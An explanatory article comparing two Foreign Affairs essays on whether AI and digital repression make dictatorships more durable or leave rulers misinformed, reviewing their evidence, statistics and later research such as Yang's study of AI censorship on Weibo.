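# Does AI strengthen dictatorships or mislead them? Andrea Kendall-Taylor's thesis and the "Spirals of Delusion" argument

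## The two essays and what they disagree about

Political scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence makes dictatorships stronger. A dictatorship, or autocracy, is here any state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Two essays in the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* brought the disagreement to a wide readership. *The Digital Dictators: How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) argues that AI and other digital tools help rulers watch, censor and divide their opponents, so that dictatorships which use them last longer. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that the same tools give rulers a distorted picture of their own countries, and that rulers who trust it make bad decisions.

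Andrea Kendall-Taylor directed the Transatlantic Security Program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, when the first essay appeared. Her co-authors, the political scientists Erica Frantz of Michigan State University and Joseph Wright of Pennsylvania State University, helped build a data set recording when dictatorships began and how they ended. "Spirals of Delusion," the second essay, is by Henry Farrell of Johns Hopkins University, Abraham Newman of Georgetown University and Jeremy Wallace, who was then at Cornell University. Farrell and Newman study international affairs and have written together on how governments use finance and supply chains as weapons. Wallace is a China specialist who wrote *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, a book on information and ideology in Chinese politics.

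### The two problems of every dictator

A dictator has to stop other people from taking power and find out what is going on in the country. Dictators can lose power through a coup, mass protests, or even an election tilted in their favor. Coups used to be the main danger, but since 2000 mass protests have brought down more dictatorships than coups have. Dictators respond with repression and with co-optation, which means offering jobs, services or privileges in exchange for support.

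Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, reduced the dictator's agenda to three aims: to know what subjects and elites are doing and planning, to influence how they behave, and to influence what they believe. The last two depend on the first, because a ruler cannot arrest a plotter or buy off a rival whom nobody has identified.

The more a ruler punishes dissent, the less citizens and officials reveal what they think, and the less the ruler knows. This is the dictator's dilemma. Farrell explained in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that rulers want to know how unhappy people are but also want to keep unhappy people from discovering how many others are unhappy. So some rulers run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems.

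Besides staying silent, people engage in preference falsification, which means publicly stating opinions they do not hold, out of fear or for gain. A clerk who thinks a new policy is foolish may praise it at a staff meeting to improve their chance of promotion. A ruler who then counts the clerk as a supporter is mistaken, which can be worse than not knowing the clerk's opinion.

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues open with the Stasi, East Germany's security service, as a model of control through repression that rulers can now rival with software and far fewer people. By 1989 the Stasi employed almost 100,000 people and by some accounts had between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. Farrell, by contrast, uses East Germany's collapse to show that a crisis can bring down a regime without warning when many citizens are quietly angry.

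### What the disputed terms mean

Regime survival means that the ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders stay in place, even if the leader changes. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, date the Cambodian regime from 1979, although Hun Sen became prime minister only in 1985. They treat Egypt from 1952 to 2011 as one regime, through several presidents. Kyrgyzstan, where protesters drove out one ruling group in 2005 and another took over, has two entries.

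Digital repression is the use of the internet, social media and AI to censor, watch or punish citizens in order to keep political control. It includes many methods that do not need AI, such as the nationwide internet shutdown that the Iranian government imposed during the protests of November 2019. Frantz and colleagues found that Eritrea and Tajikistan repress online more than their technical capacity would lead one to expect, and they explain such cases by crude measures like shutdowns, which take little skill. Much of the evidence that AI strengthens dictatorships concerns digital repression in general, so it does not by itself show the effect of AI.

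Machine learning, the branch of AI that matters most in this dispute, uses statistical methods to find patterns in examples, called training data, and make guesses about new cases. A social media company that wants to automate its censorship, for example, can train a program on a million posts that human censors have already deleted or left alone. The program learns which words and images are associated with deletion, then scores every new post. Which posts it flags as dangerous depends on those examples, so if users stopped posting their real opinions years ago, the data contains little honest criticism for it to learn from.

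In a feedback loop, the results of one decision inform the next. YouTube, for example, recommends a video, records whether the viewer keeps watching, and adjusts the next recommendation. Elections work in a roughly similar way. A government raises a tax, voters punish or forgive it, and politicians learn from the result. Such a loop corrects mistakes only if the information that comes back is accurate, and much of the second essay's argument depends on that condition.

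### From the Arab Spring to 2022

The argument grew out of disappointment with the internet and the mobile phone, which many people around the turn of the millennium had expected to weaken dictators by giving citizens information and a means of organising. Those hopes peaked in the early 2010s, during the Arab Spring, when social media helped protesters oust four of the world's longest-ruling dictators, in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. Even *Liberation Technology*, the Journal of Democracy essay whose title became a label for this hope, warned that autocratic governments were learning to master the same tools, and that political organisation and strategy would help decide the outcome.

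In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an *Atlantic* essay adapted from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, concentrating them was inefficient because nobody at the centre could process everything in time. Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States. He argues that machine learning may turn this main handicap of dictatorships into a decisive advantage, because it works better with more data. In his example, a government that ignores privacy and pools everything about a billion people will get better algorithms than one that holds partial records on a million.

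Harari also feared surveillance so close that a biometric bracelet might reveal a North Korean's anger at a picture of the leader, and manipulation by bots that play skilfully on people's emotions. He presents one case as a preview of total surveillance, but it is just as good an example of a state acting on bad information. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning!" in Arabic on Facebook beside a picture of himself with a bulldozer. A translation algorithm rendered this as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him before they discovered the mistake. This was a false positive, a harmless person flagged as a threat.

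The essay by Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors followed on 6 February 2020, in the March/April issue of *Foreign Affairs*. It does not mention Harari, who had reasoned from the nature of information. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues instead drew on data about protests and the fall of regimes, and argued that dictatorships had learned to use digital tools against the crowds those tools had helped to gather. The statistical study came out in March 2020 as a working paper of the Varieties of Democracy Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that measures political systems. Frantz and colleagues were firmer about their findings on protest than about those on regime survival, which they called mixed.

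*Spirals of Delusion* appeared online on 31 August 2022, in the magazine's centennial issue. It is not a direct reply to Kendall-Taylor, although it came later, in the same magazine, and took the opposite side. Farrell and colleagues never mention her or her co-authors. They attribute the belief that AI helps autocrats to "Yuval Harari and a host of other scholars", and the phrases they quote in support of that belief, "favors tyranny" and "emotional buttons", are Harari's. Kendall-Taylor might well be one of the unnamed scholars, but the essay does not discuss her data. Farrell and colleagues were also arguing against treating AI as a race for dominance between China and the United States.

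Farrell wrote in 2023 that he could not speak for his co-authors, but that he had written "Spirals of Delusion" out of irritation with Harari, whose article he thought had been warping the debate since 2018. He described the essay's bold arguments as "plausibility claims" on which nobody should have staked their life. The two essays therefore differ in their support as well as their conclusions. The first rests partly on statistics about digital repression in general, while the second is an argument about machine learning, illustrated largely with older forms of bad information.

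### Staying in power and deciding well

The two essays disagree much less than they seem to, because they mainly try to explain different things. Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors focus on whether regimes survive, while Farrell, Newman and Wallace focus on whether rulers understand their countries well enough to govern them. Harari's central prediction, that centralised systems would become more efficient, was also about decision-making, so "Spirals of Delusion" (2022) contradicts him directly and Kendall-Taylor only indirectly.

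A regime can survive disastrous decisions. Some 30 million people died in China's great famine between 1959 and 1961. Ideologically driven policies brought it on, and provincial officials helped hide it by misreporting their statistics. Farrell and colleagues cite the famine as a consequence of the leadership's blindness to reality, yet the Communist Party, in power since 1949, kept its hold. Heavy repression, however, does not guarantee survival. Tunisia's old regime ranks third in Frantz and colleagues' ranking of average digital repression since 2000, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but it fell in 2011.

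Both essays could be partly right, because AI might help a regime break up protests while leaving its leader worse informed about the economy, an epidemic or the strength of a neighbouring army. The subtitle of the 2022 essay is about AI making dictators "more dangerous", and a more dangerous dictator could still stay in office for a long time. A deluded ruler's mistakes may harm citizens or foreigners rather than the ruler.

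*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, presents an economic model of dictatorship in which repression lowers the immediate threat but raises what the dictator stands to lose later. With more at stake, the dictator prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, which makes a wrong policy more likely. The argument does not depend on AI. It shows that even a perfectly rational ruler can become safer from immediate threats and more prone to error at the same time, though a model cannot show how often this happens.

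### Where the two cases collide

The two essays still disagree, most plainly about what rulers can learn. Frantz and colleagues accept that repression makes people hide their views, but they write that new technologies "can ease this dilemma" because governments can spot discontent early and respond to it, if only cosmetically. They grant that governments may not yet be able to use all the data they collect, but expect better analysis to improve governments' understanding of public opinion. Farrell and colleagues instead expect machine learning to create a false appearance of consensus that conceals divisions until it is too late.

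Both sides discuss how Chinese censors have left many complaints about local officials online, apparently because the complaints are useful to the leadership. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues treat this as an example of digital tools helping the central government monitor its own officials. Farrell and colleagues consider this source of information fragile. They argue that Beijing increasingly stresses social harmony and the protection of high officials, and that once software can easily find and remove complaints, leaders will have a harder time seeing their own mistakes. The leadership got this information because censors held back, which is a political choice. Machine learning makes complaints easier both to read and to delete, so much depends on which a government wants more.

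Whether AI strengthens or misleads a ruler also depends on what the ruler is trying to find out. Phone records can show whom an organiser met last night, even if the organiser would lie to a pollster. It is harder to learn what millions of people think of a policy, because that depends on their willingness to say so. The argument that AI strengthens dictatorships is therefore more convincing when the ruler is tracking individuals, and the argument that it misleads them is more convincing when he is trying to gauge public opinion. Farrell and colleagues would not entirely concede the point even about tracking individuals. They point out that a program that learns to identify dissidents from arrest records will also learn the prejudices of the officials who made the arrests.

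The essays also disagree about what happens over time. Farrell and colleagues allow that surveillance may work in the short term, but they claim that errors then pile up and will eventually cause unrest and instability. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues foresee citizens and governments taking turns to gain the upper hand, and they trust open societies to adapt better in the long run, but they describe no process by which digital control itself weakens the regime that uses it. *Strong Yet Brittle*, a report by the Alliance for Securing Democracy at the German Marshall Fund, cites the 2020 essay and takes both positions, arguing that digital authoritarianism has strengths and will also become a regime's Achilles' heel.

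That combined view is hard to test. The data from Frantz and her co-authors end in 2017, and a regime whose problems are building looks the same as a secure one in survival data until it falls.

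## Kendall-Taylor's case that digital tools keep dictatorships in power

Kendall-Taylor and her colleagues start from a change in how dictatorships end. Coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended about 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for only about 9 percent of the falls and protests for 23 percent. The recent percentages come from a small number of cases. Of the 44 regimes that fell from 2000 to 2017, protesters ousted ten, and another 19 lost power through elections. Kendall-Taylor and her colleagues partly credit protest for those election losses too, because many of the elections followed mass protest campaigns.

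Protest is also a routine nuisance for these regimes. Frantz and colleagues found at least one protest of 50 or more people in 58 percent of the country-years (one country in one year) they studied. Over the whole period, from 2001 to 2017, 94 percent of the regimes faced at least one such protest.

These figures describe the fall of whole regimes. But insiders oust most individual authoritarian leaders, as Yoo and Moon (2025) note in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*. Rulers who feared coups used to overpay their security services, or rotate senior officials so that nobody could build a following. Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors argue that rulers who fear mass protests have turned to digital tools.

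### What the tools do for a ruler

A government that knows who the organisers are can arrest them before anyone marches. The Chinese government pools tax returns, bank statements, purchasing histories and medical records, and uses AI to search them for likely dissenters. Frantz and colleagues compare this to doctors looking for early signs of disease in people who seem healthy. In Xinjiang, where the government has detained more than a million Uighurs in camps, facial-recognition gates control who may enter or leave a neighbourhood. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) predicts more of this, based on a game-theory model in which dictatorships foresee how new technology will help protesters and step up their own use of it to stop protests before they start.

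Even when people are already angry, a government can make it hard for them to find each other. As protests grew in Hong Kong in 2019, Chinese censors removed posts about them on the mainland almost immediately. That summer, the Russian government cut off mobile internet in parts of Moscow during demonstrations. It also floods social media with pro-government stories so that criticism is harder to find.

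Kendall-Taylor and her colleagues also describe uses of digital tools that involve no force. Leaders can check on their own officials by reading what citizens post about them. Online polls and consultation sites, such as China's "You Propose My Opinion", let leaders gauge opinion and may please people even if no policy changes. Farrell, Newman and Wallace reply that AI is more likely to worsen a ruler's information. Digital tools can also help governments target rewards more precisely. Under China's social credit system, which was still taking shape in 2020, people with good scores could get discounted energy bills and faster processing of travel applications, while the government could bar people it deemed untrustworthy from planes and trains.

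Watching a population used to take many people. By one count, East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. North Korea has one for every 40, but Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one for every 5,090 and Chad under Hissène Habré one for every 10,000. Kendall-Taylor and her coauthors conclude that most dictatorships could never have built a force like the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and that software now makes one unnecessary. Regimes can also last without that many spies, as Hussein's did from 1979 until a foreign invasion in 2003.

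Rulers still need people to make arrests. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because the police and soldiers a ruler depends on can shirk, defect or disobey. Digital tools therefore save the most manpower in surveillance and much less in coercion.

A government can also buy most of what it needs. By 2020 the Chinese company Huawei had installed surveillance technology in more than a dozen authoritarian countries. In 2019 reports emerged that the Ugandan government was using the technology to hack its opponents' accounts. Israeli and Italian companies had also sold spying software to Uganda. American companies had exported facial recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. After buying the technology, a government has to train only a small group of officials, often with Chinese help.

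### Cambodia after the 2013 election

The essay's main example is Cambodia. Before the July 2013 election, traditional media gave the opposition little coverage, so it campaigned online. The election was fraudulent, and thousands of people protested to demand a new one. Hun Sen's government responded with force and digital repression. One internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook in August 2013, and in December the authorities in Siem Reap province closed more than 40 internet cafés. In 2014 the government announced a "Cyber War Team" to look for hostile activity online, and in 2015 it passed a law giving it broad control over telecommunications companies. The number of anti-government protests in Cambodia fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

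The timing only partly fits the argument. Frantz and colleagues write that the movement began to die off by July 2014, but they date the Cyber War Team to late 2014 and the law to late 2015. Those two measures may have kept protest from returning, but they cannot have started the decline. The earlier digital measures, such as blocking websites, were local or temporary, and the government was using brute force in the same months, so it is impossible to tell from Cambodia alone which of them mattered. Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors claim only that the movement fizzled out "partly" because of the digital measures.

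### The six-item index

To find out whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from country experts' ratings. The experts rated how far each government censors political posts on social media, how thoroughly it monitors them, how often it shuts down social media or the whole internet, how often it blocks websites, and how widely people use platforms it controls. The researchers put the six ratings on a common scale and combined them into one score. Dictatorships score from about −1 to about 3, and one unit is slightly more than a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

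The six ratings agree closely with one another but poorly with outside counts of internet shutdowns, with correlations of only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Frantz and colleagues suggest that the outside counts include many local shutdowns, such as India's in Kashmir, while the experts are thinking of the whole country. That is plausible, but it means the index measures informed opinion about governments more than what they did.

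The main test on protest covers 88 regimes in 75 countries from 2001 to 2017. It compares each regime with itself over time to see whether Thailand, say, has fewer protests after its government steps up digital repression. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as history or geography. The researchers also controlled for population, the government's technical capacity, the public's use of online media and several other factors. They used each regime's digital repression score from the year before, because experts may rate a year with hindsight. Tunisia's score, for example, dropped sharply for 2011, the year its regime fell.

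### Fewer protests and more violence

A one-unit rise in digital repression is associated with a 4 to 6 percentage point lower chance of protest in a given year, against a baseline of 58 percent. A second measure, based on the number of protests, also falls. Frantz and colleagues obtained a negative estimate with every method they tried, and the link remained when they controlled for torture and political killing, which might otherwise have explained it.

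Digital repression probably discourages protest, but these data cannot show precisely by how much. The 4-to-6-point figure comes from kernel regression, a machine-learning method that does not assume a straight-line relationship. A simpler linear model that accounts for differences between regimes and years gives about 35 points, and another gives 13. Some of the estimates also narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

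Frantz and colleagues find that torture and political killings rise, rather than fall, when digital repression increases. Earlier increases in digital repression help predict later violence, but the reverse is not true. The researchers argue that surveillance helps police identify whom to go after, which makes violence easier to carry out and less likely to provoke a backlash. In Egypt, for example, the government installed software on dissidents' phones to read their messages and track their movements, and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

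Two other scholars support the targeting explanation. The political scientist Xu Xu found that more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression, which reduces what a dictator spends on co-optation. Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government's repression was more targeted where it could monitor the internet than where it could not. In her book *Repression in the Digital Age*, she links internet shutdowns to larger-scale and less selective violence.

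Her distinction is a problem for the index, which adds monitoring and shutdowns together although they seem to accompany different kinds of violence. The violence data measure how much torture and killing takes place, but not how carefully the state picks its victims. The cross-country results therefore support the claim that violence increases, while the evidence that it becomes more precise comes from Xu, Gohdes and individual cases like Egypt.

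### From fewer protests to longer rule

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that digital autocracies have grown "far more durable" than earlier dictatorships and contemporary ones with less technology. They point out that 37 regimes collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that those that survived had significantly higher levels of digital repression on average.

Timing explains part of that gap. The four lowest scores belong to regimes in Liberia, Ghana, Georgia and Haiti, all of which had fallen by 2004, when there was little social media to censor. Surviving regimes continued to receive ratings until 2017, as digital repression rose nearly everywhere.

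A proper test has to compare regimes in the same years and account for other differences between them. Frantz and colleagues did this in several ways. Probit is a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and a statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce. The following results are for a one-unit rise in digital repression.

| Comparison | Method | Yearly risk of collapse | Statistically significant? |
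|---|---|---|---|
| Between regimes | Kernel regression | About 1.3 points lower | Yes, but see below |
| Between regimes | Probit | Lower | No |
| Within regimes over time | Kernel regression | About 0.4 points lower | No |
| Within regimes over time | Probit | Higher | No |

The first row is the best evidence for the essay's claim. The baseline risk of collapse is 3.7 percent a year, so a reduction of 1.3 points would bring it down to 2.4 percent. If digital repression caused that reduction, it would raise a regime's chance of surviving ten years from about 69 percent (0.963 to the tenth power) to about 78 percent. That would be a useful gain for a dictator, but "far more durable" is a strong description of it.

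Even this estimate loses significance under both a probit and a linear model. A table in the paper's appendix marks it as significant, but the appendix text describes it as insignificant. The appendix's overall conclusion is that the results "offer little support for the expectation that digital repression stabilizes autocracies".

The researchers blame a shortage of data, since the analysis includes only 35 collapses. They suggest that doubling the sample would halve the uncertainty and make the probit result between regimes significant. But uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. Based on their figures, reaching significance would take more than three times as many cases, assuming that the pattern held.

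The near-zero result within regimes doesn't prove that digital repression is useless, because less than a fifth of the variation in the index comes from regimes changing over time. Comparisons between regimes have more variation, but they make it easier to confuse the effect of digital repression with that of something else. Technical capacity, which the researchers measure by things like skilled cybersecurity staff, is associated with a larger reduction in risk than digital repression is, about two points per unit. Perhaps well-organised governments last longer and are also good at censorship.

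In the essay's other comparison, the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since then. This is weak evidence about the effect of technology. The data end in 2017, so any regime that had lasted 25 years was in power by 1992, well before 2000, when the authors say digital tools began to proliferate. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz had earlier offered another explanation, that dictators learned to prolong their rule by using elections and other institutions borrowed from democracies.

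The change is also too large for digital tools to explain fully. If the typical durations are averages, ten years implies a yearly risk of collapse of about 10 percent and 25 years implies about 4 percent, a fall of six percentage points. The average dictatorship scores a little under two units above the lowest-scoring one on the index. At 1.3 points per unit, that difference would account for just over two of the six points, even if the link were entirely causal.

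Frantz and Kendall-Taylor have since stated the conclusion more firmly. In their chapter of *Digital Repression* (2023), edited by Ogden and Hagen, they write that "digital repression is making authoritarian regimes more durable", citing the 2020 working paper but leaving out its caveats. They became more cautious about democracies. The 2020 essay reports that their research had linked digital tools to a higher risk of backsliding in fragile democracies, but the 2023 chapter says that less is known about this and that the tools "may" be contributing.

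### How much of this is AI

None of the six items in the index covers AI, and the data end in 2017, before many governments had AI that could search large video archives. The essay therefore goes beyond the working paper when it states that AI has "indisputably strengthened the grip" of authoritarian regimes. Studies of facial recognition in China come closer to testing AI's effect.

Dictatorships now use AI. On 27 July 2026 Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, announced that his agency was using AI to analyse terabytes of video and had identified hundreds of suspects, according to *AI in an iron grip*, a report by the Russian investigative news site The Insider. The agency also uses AI to look for people it suspects of "extremist" activity. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes how Moscow's police have used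 Sfera, the metro's facial recognition payment system, to identify participants in earlier anti-government protests.

This is close to what Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors predicted, since the software does work that would once have taken many officers. But the figures come from an official with an interest in sounding effective, and identifying hundreds of suspects does not show that the regime is any safer. The Insider also reports that as of May 2026 only about 7 percent of Russia's 15 million cameras were connected to AI. It says the FSB, the domestic security service, had commissioned a system to read the news, pick out activists and forecast protests, but the contractor failed to finish it, and duty officers still write the daily summaries with older tools.

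### What the essay asks governments to do

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues want the United States to stop American companies from supplying dictators. They point to proposals from the Center for a New American Security that Congress restrict exports of hardware that identifies people by face, voice or gait, and consider banning American investment in companies that build AI for repression, such as China's SenseTime. They want sanctions on businesses that sell surveillance technology to abusive regimes. They also want sanctions on officials responsible for the detentions in Xinjiang under the Global Magnitsky Act, which lets the US Treasury sanction foreigners involved in human rights abuses. They recommend stronger laws on surveillance and support for watchdog groups in fragile democracies.

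Above all, they want the United States to lead in AI and to agree with other democracies on standards for surveillance. Paul Scharre, Kendall-Taylor's colleague at the think tank, repeated the call in testimony to a congressional commission. Scharre (2023) urged democracies to develop an alternative vision of digital technology that preserves privacy and individual freedom. Technical leadership alone would not achieve this, since American companies were among those selling facial recognition to Gulf monarchies.

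Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who wrote another chapter in the volume by Ogden and Hagen, is more critical of export limits. He argues that it is nearly impossible to stop general-purpose technology from spreading once companies sell it commercially. Chinese companies are also far from the only suppliers, and European, Israeli and American firms sell much more spyware. Officials told Feldstein that they bought Chinese equipment mainly because it was cheap. He would rather start with why a government wants such tools. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor partly agree. In their own chapter, they call courts, legal systems and civil society groups key to limiting abuse, but they still want the United States and its allies to tighten the rules for their own companies.

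## Farrell, Newman and Wallace's case that AI misleads dictators

Farrell published the idea in a Crooked Timber post, *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, on 25 November 2019, about ten weeks before Kendall-Taylor's essay came out. He disputed a view then spreading in Washington that machine learning was turning China into an "all-efficient Technocratic Leviathan". Like Harari, people who held this view expected mass data collection to solve the dictators' old problem with information. Farrell suspected that dictatorship and machine learning would make each other's weaknesses worse. He argued that machine learning works less well than its reputation suggests and can magnify biases already in the data. He called all this "no more than a plausible conjecture".

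The post's title plays on *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott's 1998 book about governments that saw the world only through bureaucratic categories and so missed the consequences of their own actions. Three years after the post, Farrell, Newman and Wallace developed its conjecture into an argument about feedback in "Spirals of Delusion".

### How the loop works

Designers give a machine-learning system an objective function, a formula for scoring its guesses, and the system adjusts itself to score higher. YouTube's designers chose an objective that keeps people watching. Farrell and colleagues argue that in a dictatorship, the leader's ideology shapes this choice. If a president believes that foreign agitators cause unrest, for example, the interior ministry will order software that looks for foreign contacts but not for unpaid wages.

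Officials whose promotion depends on a number have a reason to distort it, and citizens who fear arrest have a reason to post praise or nothing at all. Software trained on this data produces scores and forecasts that look objective. Farrell and colleagues borrow a phrase from the technologist Maciej Ceglowski, who called machine learning "money laundering for bias".

The leader acts on the result, which produces more data of the same kind. In the president's example, police question and arrest people with relatives abroad, and the arrests enter next year's records as confirmed cases of foreign agitation.

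Democracies produce biased data too. Amazon tried to automate part of its recruitment with a program trained on human recruiters' past evaluations, and the program discriminated against women's résumés. But people in a democracy who notice such a bias can protest and have some chance of getting it fixed. Farrell and colleagues argue that resistance is much harder in a dictatorship, where officials share the software's biases and so cannot see the problem.

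Farrell, Newman and Wallace go too far when they write that authoritarian governments have "no such mechanism" for correcting themselves. Their own essay mentions petitions and secret opinion surveys, which dictatorships used long before AI. These are poor substitutes for a free press, but a ruler who keeps using them can check the software's results against them.

### A program that learns from arrest records

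The essay's clearest example is a program that learns from arrest records to identify possible dissidents. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin has described a similar problem in policing. If software sends more police to neighbourhoods with high arrest rates, the police will make more arrests there, which seems to justify sending even more.

Suppose a country has two ethnic groups of equal size, and 100 people in each are secretly organising against the government. The police distrust the first group and have questioned three times as many of its members, so they have caught 60 organisers from the first group and 20 from the second. A program that learns from these records will rate members of the first group as three times as dangerous, although both groups have the same number of organisers.

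The effect depends on how the police use the ratings. If they keep questioning the two groups at a ratio of three to one, they will keep making arrests at that ratio, and the original prejudice will persist without growing. If they question only the people with the highest ratings, nearly everyone they question and arrest will come from the first group. After a few rounds the second group will look entirely loyal and its remaining organisers can carry on undisturbed, while the first group will have new reasons to resent the government.

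The police could discover the mistake by questioning a random sample of both groups, which a dictatorship can do as easily as a democracy. But somebody first has to suspect that the program is wrong, and an officer who defends a distrusted minority may risk their career. Farrell and colleagues give no example of a police force where this loop has developed.

### Evidence from before AI

Most of the essay's evidence comes from China. For decades, the leadership judged local officials by a few statistics, above all GDP. Rapid growth could earn an official a promotion, so many manipulated the figures or chose policies that raised GDP quickly but left long-term problems to their successors. Officials had little incentive to deal with corruption, debt or pollution.

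After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use it. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had reported a "SARS-like" illness, and kept saying there were "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Better software would not have helped Beijing, because local officials were keeping the information out of the system.

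Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty comes closest to involving AI, since Xi had long described it as a victory powered by big data and AI. Officials moved some people from rural homes into city apartments to improve the poverty figures, and some of them later fell back into poverty. But the officials were gaming a target, and Farrell and colleagues don't show that an algorithm caused the problem or hid it. Xi also found out about it and questioned whether "uniform quantitative targets" were the right approach, so bad news can evidently still reach the top, if late.

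The other two cases have even less to do with AI. Vladimir Putin seems to have invaded Ukraine in 2022 because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army, but Farrell, Newman and Wallace do not suggest that software misled him. Provincial officials hid China's famine of 1959–61 with false reports, decades before machine learning was in use. All five cases show that dictatorships suffer from bad information, but none shows AI doing harm.

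### What AI adds to an old problem

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (last revised March 2026) that dictators can end up in this position without AI. In their model, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A ruler who has jailed his rivals has more to fear if they take power, so he surrounds himself with loyal people who are less able to steer him away from a bad policy. *How Autocracies Unravel*, an article in Kellogg Insight, which Egorov's business school publishes, describes Putin as a perfect illustration of this decline, from relative competence in his first term to reliance on sycophants.

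If Egorov and Sonin are right, a spiral of delusion can happen without AI, and AI might even slow it down. A dictator who is afraid to appoint capable people could get capable analysis from a program that would not try to replace him. Cameras and satellites can show him a flooded town or an idle factory even if a governor doesn't report it.

"Spirals of Delusion" suggests that the prejudices of the leader and the officials around him shape what the program looks for and what it learns from. Policymakers also tend to treat machine-learning tools as "wise and dispassionate oracles", so a ruler might question a flattering adviser but accept the same flattery from a computer. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test whether dictators trust software more than they trust flatterers.

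AI could also delete the complaints about local officials that Chinese censors used to leave up. But the leadership could have the AI forward them before deleting them.

### Yang's experiment on Chinese censorship

The most direct test comes from Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University who independently developed a similar argument. Farrell wrote in 2023 that Yang had done the hard work of checking the idea against data, which Farrell, Newman and Wallace had not done.

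Yang wanted to know whether AI gets worse at censorship when earlier repression has made people careful about what they write. He started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. To approximate what real censors do, he scored the posts with a Chinese social media company's model for detecting politically sensitive content.

Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, found that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people start to say what they had been keeping to themselves, so the program has to process language that was rare in its training data. According to Farrell's account, Yang also found that adding large amounts of censored data brought only negligible improvements. That makes sense, because people who are avoiding a subject write little about it, however many of their posts are added.

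Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in the 2023 version of his paper and now calls it the "authoritarian data problem". The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) includes the earlier version's abstract. The findings in the abstract have not changed, and the *American Journal of Political Science* accepted the paper for publication in 2026.

This is much stronger evidence than anything in "Spirals of Delusion", because it uses real Chinese posts and a real company's model. But it covers only one step of the loop, in which fear distorts the data. Yang did not test whether leaders believe the software's output, or whether their decisions make the next round of data worse.

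His experiment also measures how well AI censors, which is different from how well it informs a ruler. A program that misses a critical post leaves it online, where officials can still read it. Poor censorship may therefore weaken a ruler's control without misleading him.

### Borrowing data from democracies

Yang also found a way for dictators to partly fix this problem. His program became significantly more accurate when he added posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, which the Chinese government does not censor. The program could learn what political criticism looks like in Chinese from these posts. One reader of Farrell's post compared this to an old joke in which communism conquers the world, but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost.

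Yang and Roberts (2023) developed the point in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. Margaret Roberts is a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies Chinese censorship. She and Yang argue that autocracies can use data from democracies to improve their tools of repression, while censorship and propaganda affect the AI that democracies build. This weakens the claim that repression must leave the software without the information it needs, because a government can silence its own citizens and still learn from people it does not control.

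Foreign data has limits because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, users keep inventing homophones, puns and euphemisms to get past the censors, and people abroad discuss politics differently from people inside China. Foreign data is also more useful for censorship than for measuring public opinion. A program can learn from Twitter how people complain about Xi Jinping, but not how many people in Henan province privately agree.

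### What rulers can learn from Weibo

Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors are more optimistic about how much rulers can learn from digital tools. Their working paper cites the economists Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu, who studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. Qin and her colleagues found millions of posts about protests and even more that accused officials of corruption. The posts about protests helped predict specific protests, and the accusations helped predict which officials would later face corruption charges.

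A government that read Weibo in those years could therefore have learned a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), a review of the research, similarly concludes that the Chinese state keeps the internet useful for monitoring while preventing citizens from using it to free themselves.

But the posts that Qin and her colleagues studied were all written before 2014, when censorship was still mostly manual. The same review reports that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI, has since begun to assist human censors and sometimes replace them. If people now write less of what they think, the government will learn less from Weibo than it did in 2013. Yang's results suggest that this has happened to some extent, at least for training a censor.

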